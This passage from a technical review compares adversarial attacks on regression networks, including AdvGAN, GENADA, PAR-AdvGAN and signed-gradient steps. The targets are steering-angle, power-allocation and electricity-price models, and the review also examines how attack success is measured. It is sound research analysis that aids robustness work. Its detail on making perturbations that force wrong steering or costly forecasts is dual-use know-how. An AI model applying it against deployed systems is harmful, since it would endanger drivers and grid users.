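Whether training a generator saves computation depends on how many inputs the attacker wants to perturb. The steering dataset has 33,805 training frames and 5,614 test frames. Ten passes over the training frames would take about 338,000 gradient evaluations through the steering model, plus the computation for the generator and discriminator. Attacking every test frame directly would take about 28,000 gradient evaluations with five signed steps per frame, or up to 561,000 with 100 Adam steps. In this example, the generator could save computation compared with Adam but not with signed steps. Its clearer advantage is that, once trained, it perturbs each input faster, which matters when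 a camera keeps producing new frames.

AdvGAN can fool the model without its discriminator. Xiao and colleagues tested versions of AdvGAN on handwritten digits, all with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The full method succeeded on 98.3% of images. Removing the realism loss lowered this to 91.1%, and using only the fooling loss and a plain L2 penalty lowered it to 86.2%. The plain penalty discourages even small perturbations, while the hinge penalises only those larger than c.

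The realism loss competes with the fooling loss, so it is odd that it helped at all. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) treats AdvGAN as an attack on a modified loss that includes realism, within an L2 limit. The best perturbation for that modified loss cannot fool the model more than the best perturbation for the fooling loss alone. The extra seven points therefore probably came from easier training or a better balance between the terms, though with only one success rate per version, they could also be due to chance.

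The evidence on realism is also weak. Xiao and colleagues showed people 100 pairs of photographs and asked which image in each pair looked more realistic. People chose the AdvGAN image 49.4% of the time, which is close to chance. But no pixel had changed by more than 0.01, so the perturbations might have gone unnoticed even without a discriminator, and the study did not test an attack without one.

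A more recent attack does without the discriminator entirely. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, attacked models that sort time series into two classes. Their generator's perturbation is

ε·tanh(G(x)),

which always stays within an L-infinity budget of ε. They trained it against a frozen classifier, with the wrong class as the target. After training they replaced tanh with the sign function, so that every value moved by the full ε. They also tested a version that runs the generator several times and takes a fraction of the budget each time.

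The table gives the percentage of test series whose predicted class changed. The generator figures are the best results from several architectures, so they are biased somewhat upward.

| Dataset and attacked model | One signed step | Ten signed steps | Generator, one pass | Generator, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
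| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |

Ten signed steps did best in six of the nine cases, but the generators often came close. Training a generator on many inputs was therefore enough to produce a strong attack without a discriminator. Baronov and colleagues mention discriminators only as a possible way to make future attacks harder to notice.

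These models were classifiers, so the results may not apply to regression models, but the method would be easy to adapt. A two-class model's decision depends on the difference between its two scores, and the generator learns to push that difference in one direction. For a regression model, the generator could be trained with a loss based on a numeric target instead.

### Can a network imitate the best attack?

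Haldar and Song treat an attack as a function that maps an input x and its correct answer y to a perturbation. The ideal function returns the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. They ask whether a neural network can approximate this function.

For a linear regression model with one input, the attacker increases the squared error most by moving the input up or down by the full budget δ. The direction depends on the sign of the model's slope and on whether its output is above or below y. As a function of the input, the ideal attack is therefore constant on either side of the point where the error is zero, and it jumps between +δ and −δ at that point. For nonlinear models, the ideal attack can vary smoothly within regions and jump at the boundaries between them.

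To construct this attack, Haldar and Song imagine a point that starts at x and moves continuously in the direction that increases the loss fastest. When the point reaches the edge of the budget, it slides along the edge until no direction along it raises the loss. A small push keeps the point from stopping at saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still rise. By their first theorem, the end point is the best attack under certain smoothness conditions.

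The proof seems to show less than this. It checks conditions that identify a local maximum, which need not be the highest point within the budget. Suppose a perturbation r of a single input changes the loss by

−r + 20r² + 150r³,

with a budget of 0.1. At r = 0 the loss rises to the left, so the point moves left and stops at −0.1, where the loss has risen by 0.15. At the other end, r = 0.1, it would have risen by 0.25. The theorem's condition that critical points lie at least one budget apart does not rule this out.

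The second theorem is an approximation result that does not depend on how the attack was constructed. A large enough network can match any piecewise smooth function to within ε, except on a small share of inputs near the jumps. The number of weights needed grows like ε^(−d/ω), where d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs actually vary and ω measures the function's smoothness. If d is 10, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many weights when ω is 1 and about 32 times as many when ω is 2.

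This theorem proves that a suitable network exists, but does not guarantee that training will find it. A third theorem covers learning from n examples, but it assumes that training gets very close to the best possible result on those examples. When d/ω is 10 for both the attack and the attacked model, the upper bound on the gap in loss shrinks at a rate close to n^(−1/6), so halving it takes about 64 times as much data. The theory therefore supports using a generator in principle, but gives little reason to expect a generator to be near-perfect for large images.

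### Can a generator beat direct search?

For any input x and budget ε, a generator that stays within the budget satisfies

|f(x + G(x)) − f(x)| ≤ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of |f(x + r) − f(x)|.

A generator can at best match the largest deviation possible within the perturbation budget. The same holds for averages and success rates, because the best perturbation for each input succeeds wherever the generator's does. If a generator beats a direct search on the same model and objective, either the generator must have used a larger budget, or the search must have been poorly designed or run out of time and so missed a better perturbation.

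On the curved two-input model from the previous section, one signed step did not shift the output, and five steps shifted it by 0.24. A generator trained on many similar inputs could learn to output the best perturbation immediately, shifting the output by 0.40. Nine signed steps would produce the same shift.

In the GENADA results for the PowerCons LSTM, the repeated generator changed 67.4% of predictions, a single signed step changed 36.1%, and ten signed steps changed only 11.3%. The ten-step search was therefore weak, since it missed perturbations that one step could find. On the Strawberry ResCNN, the generator's lead of 0.4 percentage points amounts to one or two of the 370 test series.

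Baronov and colleagues also trained generators to copy perturbations that signed steps had already produced, without further use of the classifier's gradients. One generator architecture outperformed the original attack on two of the Strawberry models, although a perfect copy would only have matched it, so the signed steps cannot have been optimal on those models.

Xiao and colleagues report that the accuracy of a digit classifier trained to resist attacks fell to 93.66% under projected gradient descent, a close relative of I-FGSM, and to 88.93% under AdvGAN. If both attacks kept to the same budget, projected gradient descent missed a successful perturbation on at least 4.7% of the images. Defensive training can make local gradients less informative, and a generator trained on gradients from many images may be less affected. An attacker could combine the methods by starting a short direct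 search from the generator's output and keeping the best result.

### A regression test with unequal attacks

Haldar and Song compared a learned attack with direct search on two regression datasets, Boston house prices and diabetes progression. They trained a small regression network and an attack network together for 400 rounds, updating each in turn. The attack network had no discriminator, and its design kept every perturbation within an L2 budget. The direct searches were a single signed step and projected gradient descent, which took 50 steps of 0.01 from each of ten starting points and kept the result with the highest loss.

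They plotted the regression losses but did not tabulate them. They describe the learned attack as comparable to projected gradient descent overall, but stronger for regression at larger budgets. By the inequality above, this means the direct search had fallen short.

A possible reason is that the search, as described, uses signed steps, which suit an L-infinity budget, whereas the budget here was L2. For a linear model with weights (3, −1, 0.5, 0.5), signed steps scaled back to the L2 budget change every input by the same amount. The output then shifts by only 77% of the maximum possible, however many steps the attack takes. If the code followed the description, this limited the search but not the attack network.

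The attack network received only x, while the direct attacks also used the correct answer y. A direct attack could therefore always push the output further from y, but the network had to predict from x alone which direction that was.

The budget determines which disadvantage matters more. Suppose the linear model's error is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and its sign can't be predicted from x. The table shows the average squared error after each attack.

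| Largest possible shift | Best attack, knows y | Signed steps, know y | Ideal network, does not know y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.92 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 36 | 23.6 | 26 |

The signed steps are the stronger attack when the budget is small, because knowing y matters more. With the large budget, the attack outweighs the original error whether it raises or lowers the prediction, so the perturbation's direction in input space matters more and the network does better. Haldar and Song report the same pattern, but their networks were not linear and it could have other causes. A fairer test would use gradient steps suited to L2 and give both attacks the same information.

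### When perturbations escalate

Running a generator several times could strengthen its attack, as extra signed steps do. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, argue that AdvGAN is badly suited to this because its perturbations grow rapidly. Each pass treats the already perturbed image as a new original, and nothing limits the total distance from the real one. If each pass can add a perturbation of norm c, the total after ten passes can reach 10c. The criticism applies less to a single pass, where the hinge loss already restrains the perturbation.

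Their remedy gives the generator both the current image and the original. Starting from x₀, each pass computes

xₜ = clip(xₜ₋₁ + G(xₜ₋₁, x₀)).

The training loss penalises the L2 norm of each new perturbation and the total L2 distance between xₜ and x₀. The generator also trains on partly perturbed images, since it will receive them as input in use. GENADA's repeated version is simpler, dividing the budget among the passes and clipping the result, as signed attacks do.

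Zhang and colleagues tested how well PAR-AdvGAN's perturbations transfer between image classifiers. The limit on what a generator can gain does not apply in the same way to transfer, because the best perturbation for one model may not be the best for another. A generator's perturbations may therefore transfer better than those from a direct search that fits one model very closely.

The comparison between PAR-AdvGAN and AdvGAN used similar but not equal perturbation sizes. With Inception-v3 as the source model, PAR-AdvGAN used a slightly smaller perturbation and succeeded on an average of 55.6% of images across seven other classifiers, against 31.0% for AdvGAN. The gap narrowed at the largest perturbation size tested, where PAR-AdvGAN succeeded on 72.8% of images and AdvGAN on 63.8%.

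With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the source model, AdvGAN scored 73.7% at the largest perturbation size, compared with 57.2% for PAR-AdvGAN. However, AdvGAN was allowed to change each pixel by up to 28, compared with 20 for PAR-AdvGAN, so this result is weak evidence about which method is better. AdvGAN's reported average perturbation was also larger, at 12.6 compared with 10.8, but all three sizes listed for AdvGAN in this test match those for the single signed step to four decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

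PAR-AdvGAN produced between 291 and 336 images per second, depending on which of three source models it was trained on. The single signed step varied more, from 177 down to 76 images per second, because it must backpropagate through the source model. A trained generator no longer uses that model, so its relative speed advantage grows with the size of the network under attack.

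## How success is measured when the output is a number

Haldar and Song judged their attacks by squared error, while Deng and colleagues counted the images on which the steering output moved by more than 0.3. These results are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. Even on the same model and inputs, different measures can rank the same attacks differently.

### Five measures

The signed deviation on input i is dᵢ = f(xᵢ + rᵢ) − f(xᵢ), and the model's original error is eᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, where yᵢ is the true value. The error after the attack is eᵢ + dᵢ.

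| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at threshold τ | share of inputs with \|dᵢ\| > τ | How far each output ends up from the threshold |
| Success in a chosen direction | share of inputs with s·dᵢ > τ, where s is +1 or −1 | Large shifts the other way |
| Mean deviation | average of \|dᵢ\| | Whether many outputs moved a little or a few moved a lot |
| Root mean square error (RMSE) | square root of the average of (eᵢ + dᵢ)² | How much of the error was there before the attack |
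| Adversarial L2 risk | average of the largest squared error within the budget | Whether a real attack could find the worst perturbation |

Whether a success rate takes direction into account matters when an attack doesn't reliably shift the output the intended way. Suppose an attack meant to steer a car to the right shifts the output on four images by 0.4, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, where positive values are to the right. At a threshold of 0.3, it succeeds on all four images if direction is ignored, but on only two if the shift must be to the right. The directional rate suits an attacker with a particular goal, but it is too lenient for judging safety because it treats a hard turn to the left the same as no change.

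Some fields use variants of these measures. One variant, for image-quality models, is the gain in score. Another, for optical flow (the estimation of motion between video frames), uses separate figures for attack strength and robustness.

### One threshold or the whole curve

Suppose two attacks perturb the same five inputs. Attack A shifts every output by 0.31, while Attack B shifts three outputs by a large amount and the other two very little.

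| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations | 0.31 on all five inputs | 0.05, 0.05, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| Success rate at threshold 0.3 | 100% | 60% |
| Success rate at threshold 0.35 | 0% | 60% |
| Mean deviation | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Raising the threshold by 0.05 turns attack A's lead of 40 percentage points into a 60-point lead for attack B. If an experimenter reports results at only one threshold, the choice of threshold can therefore decide which attack appears better, even if the experimenter didn't intend it to.

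The remedy is to plot the success rate at every threshold. A's curve stays at 100% up to 0.31 and then drops to zero. B's curve falls to 60% at 0.05, stays there until 0.9, and then drops to zero. A is ahead for thresholds between 0.05 and 0.31, and B between 0.31 and 0.9.

The mean deviation equals the area under the curve, which for B is 0.05 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.56. The curve can't be recovered from the mean, because many different curves have the same area. If one attack's curve is higher at every threshold, the choice of threshold doesn't affect the ranking. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the threshold, and the reader has to decide which deviations matter for the application.

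A sudden drop in the curve may simply reflect where an attack stopped. For example, a hinge-loss attack with a target shift of 0.31 could produce a curve much like A's. To compare such attacks at larger deviations, an experimenter would have to rerun them with larger targets.

Nguyen and Raff plotted the distribution of errors that a ten-step signed attack caused on each of six regression tasks, instead of relying on averages alone. Without a defence, four of the six distributions had two peaks, so the average may describe few of the inputs well. Nguyen and Raff also point out that a defence can lower the average squared error either by shrinking all the errors or by making the large ones rarer. Only the distribution shows which happened.

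### Deviation or error

Suppose the true value is 0, the model predicts 0.2, and the attack moves the output to −0.12. The output has shifted by 0.32, which counts as a success at a threshold of 0.3. But the attack has also reduced the error from 0.2 to 0.12. An upward shift of the same size would have raised the error to 0.52.

An attack reduces the error whenever it pushes against the existing error and moves the output by less than twice that error. This is more likely when the model is inaccurate or the deviations are small. Over a whole dataset,

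mean (e + d)² = mean e² + mean d² + 2 × mean (e·d).

The last term is positive when the attack tends to push outputs further from the truth and negative when it tends to push them back towards it. An attacker who knows the true values can make it positive.

Most attackers don't know the true target values. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, attacked a model that forecasts the next day's electricity prices, which the market has not yet set at the time of the attack. They therefore used the model's own forecast as the reference and added a little random noise to it. The noise also prevents the gradient from being zero at the start. Using the prediction as the reference also lets experimenters measure deviations on unlabelled data.

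Nguyen and Raff used both the true value and the model's original prediction as reference points. Their attacker maximises the squared error against the true value, with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on normalised inputs. They explain why attacks work in terms of numerical stability, which is defined relative to the original prediction, f(x). In a stable model, |f(x) − f(x + r)| stays below some threshold for every small r.

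*Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines an adversarial example for regression as the input within the perturbation budget that makes the model "produce an output with the largest deviation". This definition needs no threshold or target, and it gives every input a score instead of a pass or fail.

Yu and colleagues' formula, however, measures the loss against the true value, so it finds the largest error, which is not necessarily the largest deviation. Suppose the budget in the example above allows any shift between −0.32 and +0.25. The largest deviation is −0.32, which leaves an error of 0.12, but the smaller shift of +0.25 produces the largest error, 0.45.

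A definition based on the largest deviation still doesn't set a limit on acceptable deviation, but Nguyen and Raff's defence contains a possible one. During training, it penalises a change in the output only if the change exceeds the difference between the true values of a training example and its nearest neighbour. If two very similar houses sold for $200,000 and $215,000, for example, the model's estimate can move by up to $15,000 without a penalty. Experimenters could use the same rule to set an adversarial threshold for each input, but the thresholds would be noisy, since two similar houses that happened to sell for the same price would give a threshold of zero.

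### Error before and after an attack

Many studies report the error with and without an attack and use no threshold. The table shows Nguyen and Raff's results for undefended networks. Each value is an average over six training runs.

| Predicted quantity | Mean squared error, no attack | Mean squared error, ten signed steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 3.3 |
| Murders per community | 1,840 | 2,010 | 1.1 |
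| Position of a CT scan slice | 94.1 | 522 | 5.5 |
| Malware risk score | 0.067 | 0.322 | 4.8 |
| Decay of a ship's compressor | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 51 |
| Decay of a ship's turbine | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 95 |

The ratio depends heavily on the model's original accuracy. The turbine network has the highest ratio partly because its original error was tiny, and the murder network has the lowest because its original error was large. When Nguyen and Raff added their defence to the murder network, its squared error was 252 without an attack and 287 with one. Its error under attack was seven times smaller than before the defence, but the ratio rose slightly, to 1.14, so by that measure the network had become more vulnerable.

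A single signed gradient step with the same budget of 0.1 came within about 1% of the ten-step result on every task except malware. The networks had only one hidden layer, so they may have been close to linear within that budget, which would explain why extra steps made little difference on the other tasks.

An attack can multiply a model's error many times and still leave it small. In the steering experiments of Chernikova and colleagues, the attack multiplied the squared error of one image by 69, but the largest squared error on any attacked image in their plots was 0.014. The first image must therefore have started with a squared error of at most 0.0002. The dataset divides steering angles by 25, so the error on that image grew from at most about 0.4 degrees to at most about 3 degrees.

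Even these figures are uncertain, because some of the reported errors conflict. Chernikova and colleagues report a squared error of 0.05 for one attacked image, which is above the maximum in their plots. Their attack also had no fixed perturbation budget. The perturbation's L2 norm was 0.007 at the 10th percentile and 0.57 at the 90th, so the images with the largest ratios may have received the largest perturbations.

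*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, a more recent paper, also reports its results as error. Its experiments used Bayesian neural networks, which represent each weight by a probability distribution instead of a single value. All attacks had an L2 budget of 2. The table gives the RMSE on the Wine dataset, where the network predicts a quality rating.

| Model | No attack | One gradient step | 50 gradient steps | 25 steps to raise error, 25 to raise uncertainty |
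|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.75 | 15.32 | 15.19 | 22.47 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0.76 | 6.75 | 6.46 | 8.60 |
| Training against a learned attacker | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Estimating the original input | 1.11 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.08 |

For the undefended model, the choice between error and deviation hardly matters. Its RMSE before the attack was only 0.75, so the root mean square deviation under the one-step attack must have been between about 14.6 and 16.1.

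The choice of measure matters much more for the defences. The model in the last row is designed to recover the original input from the attacked one. Its error didn't rise under any of these attacks, so it looks the most robust when judged by increase in error. But the model trained against a learned attacker was more accurate under every attack in the table, so a user who cares about the quality of the predictions would choose that one.

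An RMSE above 15 is also hard to interpret. Wine ratings run from 0 to 10, so some of the attacked predictions must have been impossible ratings. A system that limited its outputs to the valid range would detect the problem or at least make smaller errors. RMSE gives the most weight to the largest errors, so a value of 15 could mean that every prediction was off by 15, or that one in a hundred was off by 150 and the rest were perfect.

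### The worst case within a budget

The last attack in the Wine table raised the undefended model's RMSE to 22.47, although it used half of its steps to increase the model's uncertainty. The 50-step attack on the error alone reached only 15.19 with the same budget, far short of the worst case. The error measured under a particular attack is therefore only a lower bound on the error a better attack could cause.

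Adversarial L2 risk avoids this dependence on the attack. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, write it as

R_r = E [ max over ‖x′ − X‖ ≤ r of (f̂(x′) − f*(X))² ],

where f̂ is the trained model, f* is the true function and r is the perturbation budget. For each input X, the formula takes the largest squared error that any allowed perturbation can cause. It then averages over inputs and over the random choice of training data. With a budget of zero, it is the ordinary mean squared error of the model as an estimate of f*.

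The formula compares the output on the perturbed input with the truth for the original input. Suppose the true function is f*(x) = 2x and the model has learned it perfectly. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can still move the output by 0.2, so the risk is 0.04 for most inputs. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the attacker changes. If someone alters a camera image, the road stays the same and the model's new answer is wrong. If the perturbation changes the real quantity that the input describes, the new answer may be right. Nguyen and Raff also assume that the true value stays fixed, and acknowledge that this isn't strictly correct.

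This effect also limits what more training data can achieve. Peng and Yang cite a result for the lowest risk that any method can guarantee, up to constant factors:

r^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of inputs and β describes how smooth the true function is. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. With one input, β = 1 and a budget of 0.1, the first term is 0.01, and the second term falls to 0.01 at 1,000 examples. Ignoring the constants, adding more examples beyond that could at best halve the total.

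Methods can rank differently under ordinary and adversarial risk. Some methods interpolate, fitting every training value exactly, including its random noise. Earlier work showed that such methods can achieve the best possible rate under ordinary risk, because the model can return to a sensible value very close to each noisy point. Peng and Yang prove that interpolating methods do worse under attack, because the attacker only has to move the input onto the noisiest training point within the budget.

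More training data can then make matters worse, because more points lie within the attacker's reach. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that at least one point is off by more than two standard deviations is about 37% with 10 points within reach and 99% with 100.

Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large neural network, so experimenters approximate it with an attack, which makes the measure depend on the attack again. They also use recorded values in place of f*, which is unknown outside simulations.

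The ranking can also depend on the size of the budget. Yu and colleagues compared several ways of training networks to discard unnecessary information about the input. On California house prices, their own method had the lowest RMSE under a single signed step with a budget of 0.1, with 0.635 against 0.641 for an older method called NIB. Under five signed steps with a budget of 0.3, NIB did better, with 0.732 against 0.755. The two tests differed in both budget and number of steps, so they don't show which one changed the order. The gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

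### Borrowing a threshold from the application

None of these measures determines how large a deviation must be to cause harm. Some experimenters have taken a limit from the task itself.

Chernikova and colleagues set the boundaries between left, straight and right at −0.15 and 0.15, or 3.75 degrees in either direction, with advice from driving experts and by looking at the distribution of angles. About 70% of the images fell into the straight class and 15% into each of the others. An experimenter could apply the same boundaries to the output of a regression model.

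In one of their own regression examples, the attack moved the predicted angle by only 2 degrees, from −4.25 to −2.25, which would change the class from left to straight. The class boundaries are meaningful to drivers, but success would again depend on how close the original output was to one of them.

The attacks on the classifiers also show why a success rate should be reported with the perturbation size. Chernikova and colleagues targeted both wrong classes for each of 300 images. They reached 100% success on both classifiers, but the attacks needed perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.82 on one and up to 121 on the other. On images of this size, 121 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

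#### A power limit

A physical or legal limit on the output gives a clearer threshold for success. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) attacks neural networks that decide how much transmission power a base station gives each mobile user. The simulated massive MIMO system has four cells, each with five users and a 100-antenna base station. The network takes the positions of all 20 users and outputs the power for each user in one cell. The total for a cell must not exceed 500 milliwatts.

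An attacker could falsify the positions by sending fake satellite navigation signals. The attack maximises the total power and succeeds if the total passes 500 milliwatts. Manoj and colleagues used 500 test inputs whose totals were within the limit before the attack. They tried a single signed step, ten signed steps with momentum (which carries over part of the earlier gradients), and projected gradient descent with 40 signed steps. As a baseline, they moved every coordinate by the full budget in a random direction.

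The table shows the share of inputs for which the network exceeded the limit. MR and M-MMSE are two methods of aiming the antennas' signals at users. The larger network has about 29 times as many parameters as the smaller one.

| Network and method | Largest change in a user's position | Random directions | Projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, MR | 42 cm | 2% | 46% |
| Smaller, MR | 57 cm | 5% | 67% |
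| Larger, MR | 14 cm | 4% | 47% |
| Larger, MR | 28 cm | 9% | 85% |
| Smaller, M-MMSE | 28 cm | 7% | 63% |
| Larger, M-MMSE | 28 cm | 8% | 90% |

Projected gradient descent had the highest success rate at every budget. All three attacks had the same L-infinity budget, but they computed 40, 10 and 1 gradients per input, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the amount of computation.

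The random baseline was especially useful for testing transfer. When Manoj and colleagues attacked the smaller MR network and tried the results on the larger one, all three attacks succeeded on 25% of inputs at 28 cm, compared with 9% for random directions. With M-MMSE, projected gradient descent succeeded on 13% at 57 cm and random directions on 14%, so that result isn't evidence of even weak transfer.

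The 500-milliwatt limit is an objective criterion, but the success rate doesn't show by how much the network exceeded it. The excess may often have been small. If every base station raises all its users' powers by the same factor, every user's signal improves relative to interference and noise, so the best allocation uses the full 500 milliwatts in at least one cell. A network trained to imitate such allocations will often output totals close to the limit, so a tiny deviation is enough to exceed it. An operator could then scale the five powers down until they fit, and the remaining harm would be a poorer allocation, although Manoj and colleagues describe the system as completely collapsed in these cases.

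#### An electricity bill

An attack's success can also be measured without a threshold, by calculating the cost of decisions based on the predictions. Kortmann and Cramer did this for demand response, in which factories shift production to hours when electricity is cheap. A neural network forecasts 24 hourly prices for the German market from the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. An optimiser then plans production to minimise the forecast cost. They attacked the forecasts for November 2024 and calculated what the resulting plans would have cost at the true prices.

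The comparison covers two attacks, each with ten signed steps and the same L-infinity budgets. The untargeted attack pushes the forecast as far as possible from its original values. The "mirror" attack targets a forecast in which expensive hours look cheap and vice versa. For example, if the forecast for an hour is €10 above the day's average, the target is €30 below it.

The untargeted attack caused two to three times as much forecast error as the mirror attack, but the mirror attack cost the factory more. With the largest attack budget, 0.5, the mirror attack eliminated all the savings from demand response for the most flexible factory in the simulation, while the untargeted attack left more than 70% of them.

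A small example shows how the reversal happens. A factory needs 2 megawatt-hours over two hours and can use between 0.5 and 1.5 megawatt-hours in each. The true prices are €40 in the first hour and €60 in the second, and the model forecasts both correctly.

| Attack | Forecast prices | Mean deviation | Use in each hour | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €40, €60 | 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | €90 |
| Raise both forecasts | €90, €110 | €50 | 1.5, 0.5 | €90 |
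| Swap the order | €51, €49 | €11 | 0.5, 1.5 | €110 |

Total consumption is fixed, so adding the same amount to every price raises the cost of every plan equally and leaves the best plan unchanged. The untargeted attack tends to shift the whole price curve in this way. The optimiser responds to price differences between hours, which the mirror attack reverses.

Kortmann and Cramer also simulated four industrial processes that use electricity to split or refine materials. The table shows the results of the mirror attack over the month.

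| Process | Savings without an attack | Extra cost, budget 0.1 | Extra cost, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine and alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Losses in euros can be reported as a total or as a share of the plant's savings. With the largest budget, the hydrogen plant lost the most money, but only the aluminium plant ended up worse off than if it had ignored prices and produced at a constant rate. With a budget of 0.1, all four plants kept more than 90% of their savings. Kortmann and Cramer judged from plots of the altered inputs that this was the largest perturbation people might overlook.

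The mirror attack is a simple rule of thumb, and neither attack directly maximises the factory's cost. An attack that did could cost the factory more at the same budget. The measure covers only the factory's own bill, not the effect on the electricity grid if many factories followed false forecasts at once.

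## Five attacks compared on three steering-angle models

Deng and colleagues ran all three families of attack on the same networks and images, with the same threshold for success. But they did not give the attacks the same perturbation budget, which makes nearly every result in the study harder to interpret, including the tests of defences.

### The networks and the threshold

Of the three steering networks, Epoch comes from a public competition run by Udacity, an online education company that also supplied the images. Nvidia designed DAVE-2. The third, VGG16, is an image classifier that Deng and colleagues turned into a regression model by replacing its last layer with a small three-layer network.

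| Network | Parameters | RMSE on test images | Threshold of 0.3 as a multiple of the RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch | 33.6 million | 0.0962 | 3.1 |
| Nvidia DAVE-2 | 6.3 million | 0.1055 | 2.8 |
| VGG16 | 68.2 million | 0.0906 | 3.3 |

Always predicting an angle of zero would give an RMSE of 0.207, so the networks roughly halve that error. They would have ranked sixth to eighth in the competition. Deng and colleagues did not test the higher-ranked networks, which had more complicated designs.

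Deng and colleagues chose a success threshold of 0.3, on a scale from −1 to 1, after drawing the paths for deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 onto a road image. At 0.3 the car clearly turned the wrong way. They also plotted success rates over a range of thresholds, and the rates for AdvGAN and the universal attacks held steady below 0.3 and began to fall there. The plot is a weaker reason for choosing 0.3, since the rates may fall there only because the attacks were designed to produce that deviation.

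The threshold is well above the networks' ordinary error. Epoch's RMSE is 0.0962, so its error can exceed 0.3 on at most about 10% of the test images. A larger share would make the RMSE higher, and the real share is probably much smaller.

The threshold of 0.3 equals 7.5 degrees if Deng and colleagues kept the scaling of the Udacity data. They probably did, since they compared their errors directly with the competition's results. But the conversion is uncertain because the scaled angles that Chernikova and colleagues describe run from −2.05 to 1.9, not from −1 to 1.

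### Settings for the five attacks

The study includes a per-image and a universal version of both optimisation and AdvGAN, but only a per-image version of the iterative attack.

| Attack | Method | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Signed steps on each image | "Perturbation control parameter" of 0.01, 5 steps |
| Optimisation | Adam on each image | Learning rate of 0.005, up to 100 steps, no stated limit on the change per pixel |
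| Universal optimisation | One perturbation, adjusted on each image in turn | Same as optimisation |
| AdvGAN | A generator that produces a perturbation for each image | Learning rate of 0.001, changes of up to 0.3 per pixel |
| Universal AdvGAN | A generator that produces one perturbation for all images | No separate settings stated |

Universal optimisation starts with a perturbation for one image. For each further image, it finds the smallest extra change that makes the perturbation work on that image and adds it to the perturbation. Deng and colleagues do not describe a step that shrinks the perturbation, so it can keep growing as the attack goes through the dataset.

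The comparison leaves out the Carlini–Wagner attack because the researchers wrongly believed it could not be adapted to regression. It therefore has no optimisation attack that searches for a good balance between the deviation and the size of the perturbation.

### Success with full access to the networks

The table shows success rates when the attacker has full access to the network, and the deviation each attack caused on one example image. Epoch's output for the original image was −0.042, which is almost straight ahead.

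| Attack | Epoch | Nvidia | VGG16 | Deviation on the example image (Epoch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% | 0.073 |
| Optimisation | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% | 0.309 |
| Universal optimisation | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.716 |
| AdvGAN | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 0.407 |
| Universal AdvGAN | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 0.508 |

The iterative attack succeeded on 36% of images on average, and the other four on 98%. Deng and colleagues argue that the gap arises because the iterative attack simply adds the signs of gradients, while optimisation searches over many steps and AdvGAN learns which features of a road affect steering. They conclude that AdvGAN seems to be the most dangerous of the five.

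The success rates of the other four attacks are too close to 100% to be much help in judging which is strongest. On the example image, the optimisation attack finished only 0.009 past the threshold, which suggests that it stops soon after it succeeds. At a threshold of 0.31 it would have failed on this image, while universal optimisation would have succeeded even at 0.7.

### How unequal were the budgets?

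The paper doesn't make clear whether the iterative attack's setting of 0.01 is the size of each step or a limit on the total change.

| Meaning of 0.01 | Largest change per pixel | AdvGAN's limit of 0.3, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each of the five steps | 0.05 | 6 times as large |
| Limit on the total change | 0.01 | 30 times as large |

On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, the iterative attack could change a pixel by at most about 3 or about 13 levels, and AdvGAN by at most about 76. The realism loss may have kept AdvGAN's changes well below its limit, but Deng and colleagues don't report the size of any attack's perturbations.

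The optimisation attack could also change each pixel much more, although it begins much like the iterative attack, which takes signed steps. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. On the first step this leaves little more than the gradient's sign, so almost every pixel moves by the learning rate, 0.005. These steps are smaller than the iterative attack's, but the optimisation attack can take 20 times as many. If all 100 steps pushed a pixel in the same direction, it would move by about 0.5.

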